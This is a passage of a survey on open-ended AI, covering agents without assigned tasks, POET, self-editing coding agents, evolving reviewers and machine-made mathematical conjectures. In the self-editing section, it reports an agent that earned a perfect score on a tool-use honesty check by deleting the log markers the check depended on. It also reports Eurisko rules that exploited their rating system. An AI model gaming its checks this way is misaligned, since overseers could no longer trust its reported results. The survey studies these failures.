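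The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Only Grok 4 did something different each time. Three runs per model is very few, and Szeider set the randomness of the outputs low, so some repetition was likely anyway. The set-up also encouraged introspection. The prompt told the models that they "exist in cycles", and they had little to investigate except the operator, themselves and what they already knew.

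In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent real files to work with and told it to be curious. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters. In each run it wrote itself a task, solved it and saved a summary for the next run. It made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all common programming exercises.

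When the agent failed to record a finished task, it often set itself the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when it saved each task, its actions and the outcome together. If a user asked for something more novel, the next task improved, but the agent did not save the request and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues report no success rates, so their study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

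### Records that need attention

An agent with an empty notebook may do nothing useful because it has nothing to work on. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) therefore gave ten models folders of invented public records about a city budget, hospital staffing, a course catalogue and waterway monitoring. The folders contained problems to find, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data, and the researchers could check any solution against the records. They collected 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

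In three-quarters of the runs, the models were given an open instruction, such as "Do what you want." They read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In most runs, they continued until the limit without writing anything. About a third of their exploring turns were spent rereading files. In the other runs, the models were told to write a short summary of the files. They produced something in 86.0% of these runs, although they read the records in only half of them.

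The difference between 18.7% and 86.0% shows that most of the models could write a file when told to, but not that they could find a worthwhile task, since writing a short summary is very easy. The 18.7% also includes a lot of filler. Apertus-8B, the most productive model, produced something in 90% of its open runs, but in 52% of them it wrote only generic files unrelated to the records. Across all the models, only 9.3% of open runs ended with a file whose checkable content was entirely correct.

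### Results from newer models

Several of these models are small, and nearly all are out of date. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion parameters and Qwen2.5-7B has seven billion, and even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. Their age matters because models change a lot in a year. According to the AI Village blog, agents from spring 2025 abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, expressed despair and gave up, while those from the following winter stayed on task and persisted through setbacks.

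The AI Village gives agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* recounts its growth from four agents to 27. The organisers usually set the goals but sometimes let the agents choose. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes one such week in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 made a toolkit for organising litter clean-ups and then started a searchable history of the village. Other agents joined in, and the history grew from 276 events to 487 in two days. GPT-5 wrote a tool for checking calendar files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 50 essays about how groups of agents work together.

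A language model wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. If it is broadly right, these agents had no trouble finding things to do. But the organisers had urged them not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", and many of their projects were about the village itself. The clean-up toolkit also continued the theme of the previous goal, cleaning up a park.

Researchers at MIT put copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on an isolated virtual island without giving them a task, as Leong (2026) reports in *Researchers Leave AI Stranded On A Virtual Island With Strange Results*. The 13 agents began inventing challenges for themselves, according to Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), and the researchers think this has the hallmarks of play. This is probably the closest any of these systems has come to play in Deutsch's sense. But virtual islands are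 a common setting for video games, and the model has presumably read a lot about the challenges that players set themselves.

Newer models may also be less drawn to easy goals. In the potion game, GPT-5 chose a two-ingredient potion 93% of the time. But when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview a choice of tasks, its preferences correlated with difficulty at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the company's report on the model. The two results are not directly comparable, because choosing a hard task from a pair is much less work than doing it.

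### Why many agents repeat themselves or do nothing

The weakest models may be unable to choose a worthwhile goal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because o3 developed its own research project and Gemini 2.5 Pro explored the potions much as people did. Kozachek and Srivastava also found that some models could identify useful work but didn't do it. In 600 further runs, they told models to "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The table shows the results for five of the ten models, as a percentage of runs.

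| Model | Wrote that it needed an instruction | Named a problem in the records | Worked on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 87% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 53% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.5-Air usually noticed a problem but never worked on one. This fits the idea that post-training teaches models to wait for instructions. Developers reward a model for doing what a user asked, so its training may include few examples without a request. Nachkov and colleagues similarly suspect that their model's training never included generating tasks.

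A model's statement that it needs an instruction is poor evidence of why it does nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it needed one in nearly every run and then usually got to work, though in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. It also ran through Claude Code, which may have made it more active. In the education folder, Qwen2.5-7B made such a statement in 60% of runs with the original prompt, "Do what you want.", and in 0% or 100% with two rewordings that mean the same thing. The agents also had no way to ask questions, and an agent told to see what needs doing has not, strictly speaking, been told to do it.

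Models sometimes keep acting without a task description. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, replaced its description with "xxxx", and told them they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on acting in 81% of its responses in a text game about household chores and 95% in a simulated online shop. In the household game, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but only 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. So a lack of cues about what to do next may contribute more to models stalling than the lack of a task.

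The environment therefore matters, but filling it with documents is not enough. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their open runs with runs of the same models in an almost empty folder. 18.7% of the open runs produced something, compared with 16.0% in the almost empty folder, a difference that could be due to chance. The documents made some models more productive, with Claude Sonnet 4's rate rising from 11% to 32%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 49% to 34%. In both settings, nothing changed unless the agent changed it, and nobody replied or used its work. The AI Village had other agents, people and projects that could fail, which may be why its agents kept busy. It also had newer models and an instruction not to wait, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

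Imitation explains which goals models choose better than it explains whether they choose at all. Szeider thinks the philosophical runs probably reflect training data, which contains plenty of fiction and speculation about AI systems wondering what they are. The palindrome checkers just as plainly come from training data. But all the leading models learn from much of the same public writing, so the consistent difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 probably comes partly from their post-training. People also get most of their goals from other people, so a borrowed goal doesn't prove that an agent is unable to choose.

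The best explanation for now is probably a combination of causes. Training prepares models to finish tasks that somebody else set, and the weaker models can't do much else. When stronger models have to find a goal, they take one that their surroundings or training data make obvious.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the model the same and changing one condition at a time. The easiest thing to change is the instruction. A model that idles when told to do what it wants could instead be told, "Choose a project that would help this team, and finish it." If it then does good work, it was already able to choose a project. If it fails, the researchers could give it a project that another model chose. Success would show that the model has trouble choosing the work rather than doing it.

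To test the effect of training, researchers could train one copy of the model on tasks it has to find for itself and another on the same tasks with instructions included. If only the first copy becomes active in unfamiliar settings, the original model's passivity probably came from its training. To test the effect of imitation, they could use the method Højmark and colleagues used to study reward-seeking. One copy would learn from invented documents in which AI systems with free time write philosophy, and another from invented documents in which the systems repair things. If the two copies then spend their own free time differently, imitation has an effect.

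The environment is also easy to vary. The folder could stay unchanged, or a simulated colleague could answer questions, use the agent's files and complain about errors. The four changes might matter only in combination, since a colleague's complaints may help only a model that has learned to look for work. Two versions of each give 16 combinations. Runs in Kozachek and Srivastava's study cost about five cents each, so 100 runs of each combination would cost around $80, plus the cost of training.

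Deutsch's gardener changed her goal when she saw something better, and counting finished projects would still miss that. Molinaro and colleagues tested a limited form of this with a fishing game. Players choose one kind of animal and try to fill a net with it. Changing to another kind empties the net, but the catches on offer shift, so changing is sometimes worth the loss. People tend to stick with their choice for too long. GPT-5 stuck with its choice even longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. However, the game awards a point for every full net, so players can change which animal they pursue but not what counts as success.

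In the AI Village, during a free week in December 2025 with no points to earn, two Gemini models began cataloguing supposed faults in their computers, including in an "Atlas of Friction". AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that an organiser told them most of the faults were their own mistakes, and they abandoned the project for more useful ones. The models could drop a goal in response to criticism, but a person had to supply the criticism. AI Digest also describes agents spending most of a free week in August on a similar catalogue.

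A better test would leave the criticism for the agent to find, without mentioning it. Once the agent had chosen a project and started work, the researchers could add a file showing that somebody had already finished the same project or that its main assumption was false. They would then record whether the agent read the file, whether it changed its plans, and whether any new project was better than the old one.

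## Systems that change their own problems and tests

A system that always works on the same problems eventually solves them or stops improving. Some researchers therefore build systems that create new problems as they learn. Others let a system rewrite its own code or replace the judge that scores its work. How far such a system can change its own objective depends on which parts its designers prevent it from changing.

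### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, present a program that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Five settings describe a course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. A small neural network steers each walker. At every moment the walker earns

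$$r=130\,\Delta x-5\,\Delta\theta-0.00035\,\tau,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moves forward, $\Delta\theta$ the change in its tilt, and $\tau$ the effort of its motors. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. It trains each walker on its own course and periodically copies the courses whose walkers score at least 200, altering the copies by, for example, widening the gaps. It adds a copy to the collection only if the original course's walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. POET gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones and removes the oldest when the collection is full.

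An earlier program evolved mazes and maze solvers together, and kept a maze only if a current solver could get through it. POET also accepts courses that no walker can finish yet, as long as some walker makes a reasonable start.

POET also tries walkers on each other's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the one training there, it takes over that course. For example, a walker that has learned to step high over stumps might also be good at stairs, and nobody has to predict this.

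Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers needed training on other courses to solve the hard ones. They trained new walkers directly on each of three hard courses that POET had created and solved, using POET's training method, with five runs per course and up to 16,000 training steps per run. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of the first serious obstacle.

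The reward explains why. Suppose a walker has earned 30 points when it reaches a wide gap. If it stops, it keeps them. If it jumps and falls, it ends with −70, and if it clears the gap and finishes the course, it ends with 240. With a probability $p$ of success, jumping is better only if

$$240p-70(1-p)>30,$$

so $p$ has to be above about 32%. An untrained walker hardly ever clears a wide gap, and training therefore teaches it to stop. On a course with narrow gaps, jumping pays much sooner, and the walker still has the skill when POET widens the gaps.

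The comparison favours POET somewhat because the researchers picked courses that POET had already solved, which excluded any course that direct training can solve and POET can't. Woolley and Stanley's attempt to breed the Picbreeder skull again had a similar weakness. But Wang and colleagues also built a control program that worked up to POET's courses through a direct series of easier versions. It too failed on many of POET's courses, so gradually raising the difficulty was not enough. They also found the transfers between courses essential.

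POET can make its courses harder and more varied for a long time, but people chose the five settings, the reward and the limits of the filter, so it can't add a door to a course or start rewarding walking backwards. Wang and colleagues accept that a truly open-ended process would eventually have to change the reward as well. According to a follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original program also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

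### Tasks written as programs

OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI, has a language model write each new task as a program that sets up a simulated scene and tests whether the agent succeeded. The model can therefore create any scene the simulator can run. OMNI-EPIC also uses OMNI's method of judging interest to screen out dull tasks.

This freedom makes the tests less reliable. POET's pass mark means the same thing on every course, but a language model that writes a new test for every task can get one wrong. If the task is to carry a box over a bridge and the code checks only where the box ends up, an agent can pass by throwing it. The archive of tasks would then wrongly record that the agent had learned to carry the box across.

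### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003, Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this machine works and then extends it. The original machine begins with one coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from an archive and has that agent edit its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it runs.

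Programming suits this method because an agent that gets better at programming, unlike one that gets better at writing poetry, should also get better at editing itself. The machine relies on a step it can't edit, in which a language model reads the record of a task, including hidden tests that the agent never saw, and writes an instruction for one improvement.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, most of which the search had not used. The gain on the full set was about two-thirds as large, so part of the gain on the search tasks probably came from fitting those particular tasks. The failure was clearer in a separate test, where the researchers scored an agent on how rarely it falsely claimed to have used tools. The agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the check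 depended on.

A hyperagent is a single program that can edit all of its own code. It combines an agent that does the tasks with an agent that makes the improvements, which starts with the instruction to modify any part of the code. Zhang and colleagues tried this on programming, where it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also tried it on predicting from a research paper's text whether a conference had accepted it, and on writing rewards for training a four-legged robot, where the final test was a jumping task that the agents had not practised. The table gives median scores from five runs.

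| Method | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents that can't change how they improve | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in predicting acceptance overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so the first half of the rise required only a readable answer. A reviewer written by hand by other researchers is a better comparison, and it scored 0.63. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance on both kinds of work.

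The hyperagents learned something about how to improve. They built a memory and a record of past scores, and one hyperagent's notes described an early version as accurate but too harsh and a later one as better balanced. Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved hyperagents to the unfamiliar job of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the improving part fixed for 50 rounds. The best graders these hyperagents produced agreed with human grades 63% of the time, while the starting hyperagent's graders typically scored zero. Moving only the improving part gave 62%, and moving only the part that does the tasks gave 10%.

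This advantage was mostly a head start. After 200 rounds in which both kinds of hyperagent could keep changing how they improved, the experienced ones reached 64% and the new ones 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Progress in all these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect the fixed tasks and tests are responsible, and suggest generating new tasks as the system runs, as OMNI-EPIC does.

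In the main experiments, a hyperagent couldn't change the rule for choosing which agent to edit next. That rule gives agent $i$, with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children (versions made directly from it), the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores. If that average is 0.70, an agent that scores 0.70 and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 0.60 and has none gets 0.27, so the search is five times as likely to try it. In a side experiment, hyperagents began with random choice and could write their own rule. They soon arrived at versions of a standard formula that gives a bonus to options tried less often. Average test scores were 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.53 with the rule above, though again these differences could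 be chance.

### Replacing the judge

A hyperagent can't change the test that decides whether it has improved. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets part of that test change. The system evolves writers together with reviewers, or programmers together with code reviewers. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

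The search runs in stages. During each stage, one fixed reviewer scores all the writers' work, while possible successors practise on material that people have already judged, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a successor replaces the reviewer only if it does better on this material. The system then deletes every score that the old reviewer influenced, so that it doesn't mix two standards.

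The system has more evidence about some reviewers than others, so it compares them using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy. After $S$ correct and $F$ incorrect judgements, the estimate is the fifth percentile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$. A reviewer that is right 8 times out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one that is right 75 times out of 100 gets about 0.67. The second would rank higher even though its success rate is lower.

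The table compares what each system can change. All of them also have fixed hardware and, apart from POET, a fixed underlying language model.

| System | Can change | Can't change |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Courses, walkers and their pairing | Kinds of obstacle, reward, filter |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks and the tests for them | Simulator, judge of interest |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's program | Benchmark, instruction step, choice of parents |
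| Hyperagents | The whole agent, including how it improves | Tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, how they improve, and learned reviewers | Labelled material, rule for replacing reviewers |

A fixed reviewer gave the search a target it could fully meet. In one run without replacements, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although the conferences had accepted only half of the human papers in the labelled set. Replacing reviewers helped less than one might expect by this measure. In the full system, the writer's own reviewer still accepted about 90% of the writer's papers.

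In a better comparison, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer and 38.8% of papers by a Red Queen writer found at a similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but the Red Queen writer also did better with each of the other three. No person reviewed the papers, so the result may show only that the writer became better at satisfying several automated reviewers.

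Iacob and colleagues also found that the reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To counter this bias, they collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its possible successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind and was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer. However, equal acceptance rates need not be fair, because the two sets of papers may differ in quality. The method also assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

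On a programming benchmark, the Red Queen system's best programmer solved 82.1% of the 28 test tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best one from a search with a fixed evaluator, a difference of only two tasks. Little of that difference can be due to the code reviewer. Every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all the code it was given, whether or not the code worked, and the last one came into use only after the search had produced its best programmer. Most accepted changes affected code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may still have helped the programmer indirectly.

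### The AI Scientist's open-ended mode

Sakana AI and university researchers developed The AI Scientist to do machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. In its open-ended mode, it gets a broad topic but no starting program. A language model proposes ideas and compares them with published work. The system then tries different experiments in a branching search and writes up the results.

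In 2025, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and human reviewers gave one of them scores high enough for acceptance. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and people had picked the three papers from a larger number, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system chooses ideas.

The system also uses an automated reviewer to improve its papers. Iacob and colleagues tested that reviewer's prompt on 100 papers, half of which had been accepted at conferences, and it gave the right verdict on 63% of them. Random guessing would be right about half of the time, so this is a rather weak guide to which ideas deserve more work.

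### New concepts and ways to judge them

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current systems lack two abilities that open-ended invention requires. The first is the ability to create new basic concepts and keep them for later use, instead of recombining concepts that people supplied. Negative numbers, for example, were a new concept that gave meaning to subtractions that had previously made no sense. Cao and Yang call the absence of this ability the vocabulary gap. It resembles Deutsch's complaint that updating probabilities can't add a new explanation to those already being considered. The second is the ability to tell whether a new concept is worth keeping when no existing test measures its value, and they call its absence the verifier gap.

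They also propose a test for useful concepts. Let $L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a system can find in language $\mathcal L$ with a search budget $B$, and count it as infinite if the system finds none. Adding a concept $\pi$ turns the language into $\mathcal L'$. The concept should then pay for its own length over a family of tasks $F$,

$$L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L'}(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L}(f),$$

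and it should bring some tasks within reach for the first time. Suppose a new function takes 60 characters to define and shortens each of ten 100-character programs by 20. The total falls from 1,000 characters to 860, so the function pays for itself. With only two such programs, the total would rise from 200 to 220.

The two conditions don't work together as written. If even one task was out of reach before, the sum on the right is infinite, so a concept that brings every task within reach meets the first condition regardless of its length. If any task remains out of reach, both sides are infinite and even a very useful concept fails. Counting only the tasks that the system could solve both before and after would fix the first condition.

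POET supports Cao and Yang on the vocabulary gap, because it can't add a sixth setting to the five that describe a course. Its walkers can solve courses that direct training couldn't, but POET can't use a skill they learn, such as jumping, as a building block for describing new courses.

Hyperagents are a harder case for them. After learning from tasks involving papers and robots, the part of the system that makes improvements could produce a working mathematics grader within 50 rounds, which the starting version typically failed to do. This seems to meet the second condition. But a new hyperagent produced one by itself in 200 rounds, so whether the task had been "out of reach" depends on how many rounds are allowed. The memory and the record of scores are also familiar tools that must have appeared many times in the language model's training data. The experiment is good evidence that a system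 can keep a useful tool and apply it elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that it can invent one.

Cao and Yang divide the verifier gap into two problems. The first is that a standard may exist but take a long time to apply, as with a drug that needs years of trials. A system can use a quick estimate and correct it when results arrive. The second, harder problem is judging a concept whose value depends on questions that nobody can ask yet. Cao and Yang count the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a partial exception to the gap because its reviewers change during the search.

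It is only a slight exception. To replace the old reviewer, a new one must agree better with decisions that people have already made. If a reviewer correctly gave high scores to a kind of paper that conferences had always rejected, its measured accuracy would fall and it would probably never replace the old one. The system can get better at applying the old standard but has no way to find a better one. When Iacob and colleagues wanted reviewers to be stricter with AI-written papers, they had to add that criterion themselves.

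Removing the labelled material would create a different problem. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for judging what was worth pursuing. Some of its rules gained high ratings by exploiting the rating system. Cao and Yang conclude that a system needs to keep checking its quick estimates against real outcomes, but such checks don't help with a concept that has no outcomes yet.

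People partly get around this by keeping ideas that they can't yet judge. Cao and Yang point out that many researchers follow their curiosity into subjects that look useless, and that some of their findings become valuable much later. An archive can keep such ideas for a program, but this helps only if the search returns to them. Under the hyperagents' rule, when the best agents average 0.70, an agent that scores zero and has no children gets a weight of 0.0009, so the search would almost never use it even though it stays in the archive. Designers could make a share of the choices at random, which helped when Earle and colleagues tried it in their version of Picbreeder.

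## Making and choosing conjectures in mathematics

Mathematicians publish many ideas as conjectures before they can prove or disprove them, and some stay open for centuries. Work on a conjecture includes stating it, settling it with a proof or a counterexample, and judging whether it was worth stating. In 2026 AI systems became very good at settling conjectures. They can also state huge numbers of new ones, but judging which ones are worth pursuing still depends heavily on people.

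### What a proof checker can test

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Developers can reward a model for each proof that Lean accepts, so nobody's taste affects the score. They can reward the model for refuting a conjecture in the same way, since a counterexample proves a conjecture false.

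Lean can check a proof, but it can't test whether a conjecture is worth stating. It accepts a proof that 2 + 1 = 3 by the same criteria as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A false conjecture can also be worth stating if its counterexample teaches people something. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes proving from conjecturing by the source of the reward. When someone specifies a theorem, the reward for proving it comes from outside the system, but a system that also has to find the statement needs a reward of its own. Epoch AI, a research group, relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems by significance for a benchmark, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

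A proof checker also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined 20 unproved statements from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated from ordinary language. Four were mistranslations, and 13 of the 20 were impossible to prove, often because the original problem left out an assumption.

### AM, Eurisko and Graffiti

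Douglas Lenat's AM, described in his 1976 dissertation, was the first well-known program to look for interesting mathematics. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and 243 rules of thumb, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). AM used some rules to propose new concepts and others to estimate how interesting a concept was, which determined what it worked on next. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Applying it to the number of divisors a number has leads to numbers with only two, the primes. AM also arrived at the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It judged its conjectures by examples and did not try to prove them (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*).

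AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat thought this was because he had written its rules for sets and simple arithmetic, so they gave less guidance as the concepts became more complicated, and AM couldn't write new rules. His next program, Eurisko, could write its own. Its best-known success was in a war game about space fleets, where its designs won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat had discarded poor results as it ran, and he credited the wins about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He later concluded that such programs needed far more everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a long project to supply it.

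The credit for AM's discoveries was also in dispute. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the dissertation's account of AM did not match the program, and that at least one important step relied on special-purpose code. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's success by pointing to Lisp, the language in which it stored its concepts as short programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics, they argued, that a small change to a meaningful program often produces another meaningful one. If they were right, much of the credit belongs to Lisp, and AM stalled partly because its later concepts needed longer programs, in which small changes seldom produce anything meaningful.

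Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, was less ambitious, and mathematicians took more interest in its output. It worked on graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The program stored many graphs, calculated various numbers for each, and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. To avoid a flood of dull ones, it kept a new upper bound $\beta$ on some quantity only if the bound improved on all the earlier bounds $\beta_1,\beta_2,\dots$ for at least one stored graph $G$:

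$$\beta(G)<\min_i \beta_i(G).$$

The computer program Graffiti conjectured that the average distance between two points of a connected graph, counted as the number of lines on the shortest path between them, is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. For three points in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the largest such set is the two end points, so its size is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and other mathematicians went on to prove or refute many more of Graffiti's conjectures. Graffiti therefore met a demanding criterion for machine-made conjectures that *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) discusses, that they be important enough to start new research.

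### Rewarding conjectures that are hard but provable

Modern systems often pair a conjecturer, which proposes statements, with a prover. Poesia and colleagues built one called Minimo that starts with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic. A single language model, untrained at first, does both jobs. The program restricts it to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement, so even random choices produce well-formed conjectures. After each batch of 200 conjectures, the program calculates how likely the current model was to produce each proof it found. Conjectures whose proofs fall in the least likely tenth count as hard, and the model learns to write hard conjectures on request.

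At first, the prover succeeds on only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, so the program also learns from failed proof searches. Suppose it conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search fails but derives 2 + 1 = 3, which the program records as a true statement with a proof. Without this step, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy statements.

Over five rounds, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. The trained models also proved more theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game, neither of which they had trained on. But the group theory conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was

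$$\text{for every } g,\ \text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2 \text{ then } e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))).$$

Multiplying by $e$ changes nothing, so both sides reduce to $e$. Even after much training, the conjecture is still just a longer version of $e=e$, which was among the program's earliest conjectures. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't define new concepts or reuse theorems it has proved, so the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer.

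Dong and Ma's system starts from a model that has already learned from libraries of formal proofs. The conjecturer sees a theorem, its proof and a lemma that the proof uses, and proposes something related. The prover then attempts each conjecture $c$ 32 times. If $s$ attempts succeed, the conjecturer trains on $c$ only if

$$0<\frac{s}{32}\le\frac14,$$

so between one and eight successes are enough. A filter then removes the fifth of the remaining conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, to discourage artificial complication. Finally, to limit diversity collapse, the program favours conjectures that resemble unproved statements in LeanWorkbook. This only partly works. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures still tend to concentrate on particular topics.

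The method worked very well as training for the prover, which proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result. At one point in a related run, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts to prove LeanWorkbook's unproved statements succeeded, which left the prover almost nothing to learn from. The generated conjectures gave it far more, because it could prove about half of them.

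The conjectures are mostly exercises. One is that for whole numbers $x$ and $n$, dividing $x^n-1$ by $x-1$ leaves a remainder of at most 1, when in fact the remainder is always 0. The rule for selecting conjectures resembles POET's filter for obstacle courses and suits a learner for the same reason, but it measures difficulty, not importance. It would have rejected the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, because no prover could have proved it in 32 attempts.

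### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to evolve a measure of how interesting a concept is instead of writing one by hand. Their program starts from a few definitions and combines them by fixed rules. For example, it can turn "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means that $x$ divides $y$. Most combinations are dull, so a short scoring program rates the concepts and the search develops the highest-rated ones. A language model writes variants of the scoring program, and evolution keeps the variants that lead to the most items on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. The table gives the average number of items found in a one-minute run.

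| How the search rates concepts | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Measures GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Evolved measures | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved measures with a library of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 |

The best hand-written measure favours concepts that take few steps to build. Evolved measures clearly did better, and runs that started from arithmetic found powers and prime numbers. But the textbook list is a fixed objective, so a scoring program gets no credit for leading to a valuable concept that isn't on the list. Even the best measures scored equality too highly and filled the search with redundant statements.

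*What makes a theorem interesting?* studies which results mathematicians single out, using data from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib's contributors list the main results of each file, link some theorems from lists of famous ones, and refer to some by name. The study fits a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the statement and how many fields the proof draws on, and compares it with a language model's ratings. The table shows how often each method ranks a theorem that people singled out above one in the same field that they didn't, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

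| Method | Main results | Famous lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| All features | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model that sees the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Features and language model together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The features predicted people's choices without information about how later theorems used the result, and adding that information did not improve the predictions. The three groups of choices also rested on similar standards, since a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of each group's predictable signal. These weights favour results whose proofs are deep, draw on several fields, and are long relative to the statement.

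This is encouraging for an agent that has to sort through its own theorems. It is less useful for choosing which conjecture to attempt, because several of the features come from the proof, which an open conjecture doesn't have. The weights are also based on past choices, so they may be wrong for a new kind of mathematics, which is an example of the verifier gap.

### The Theorem Evolution Graph

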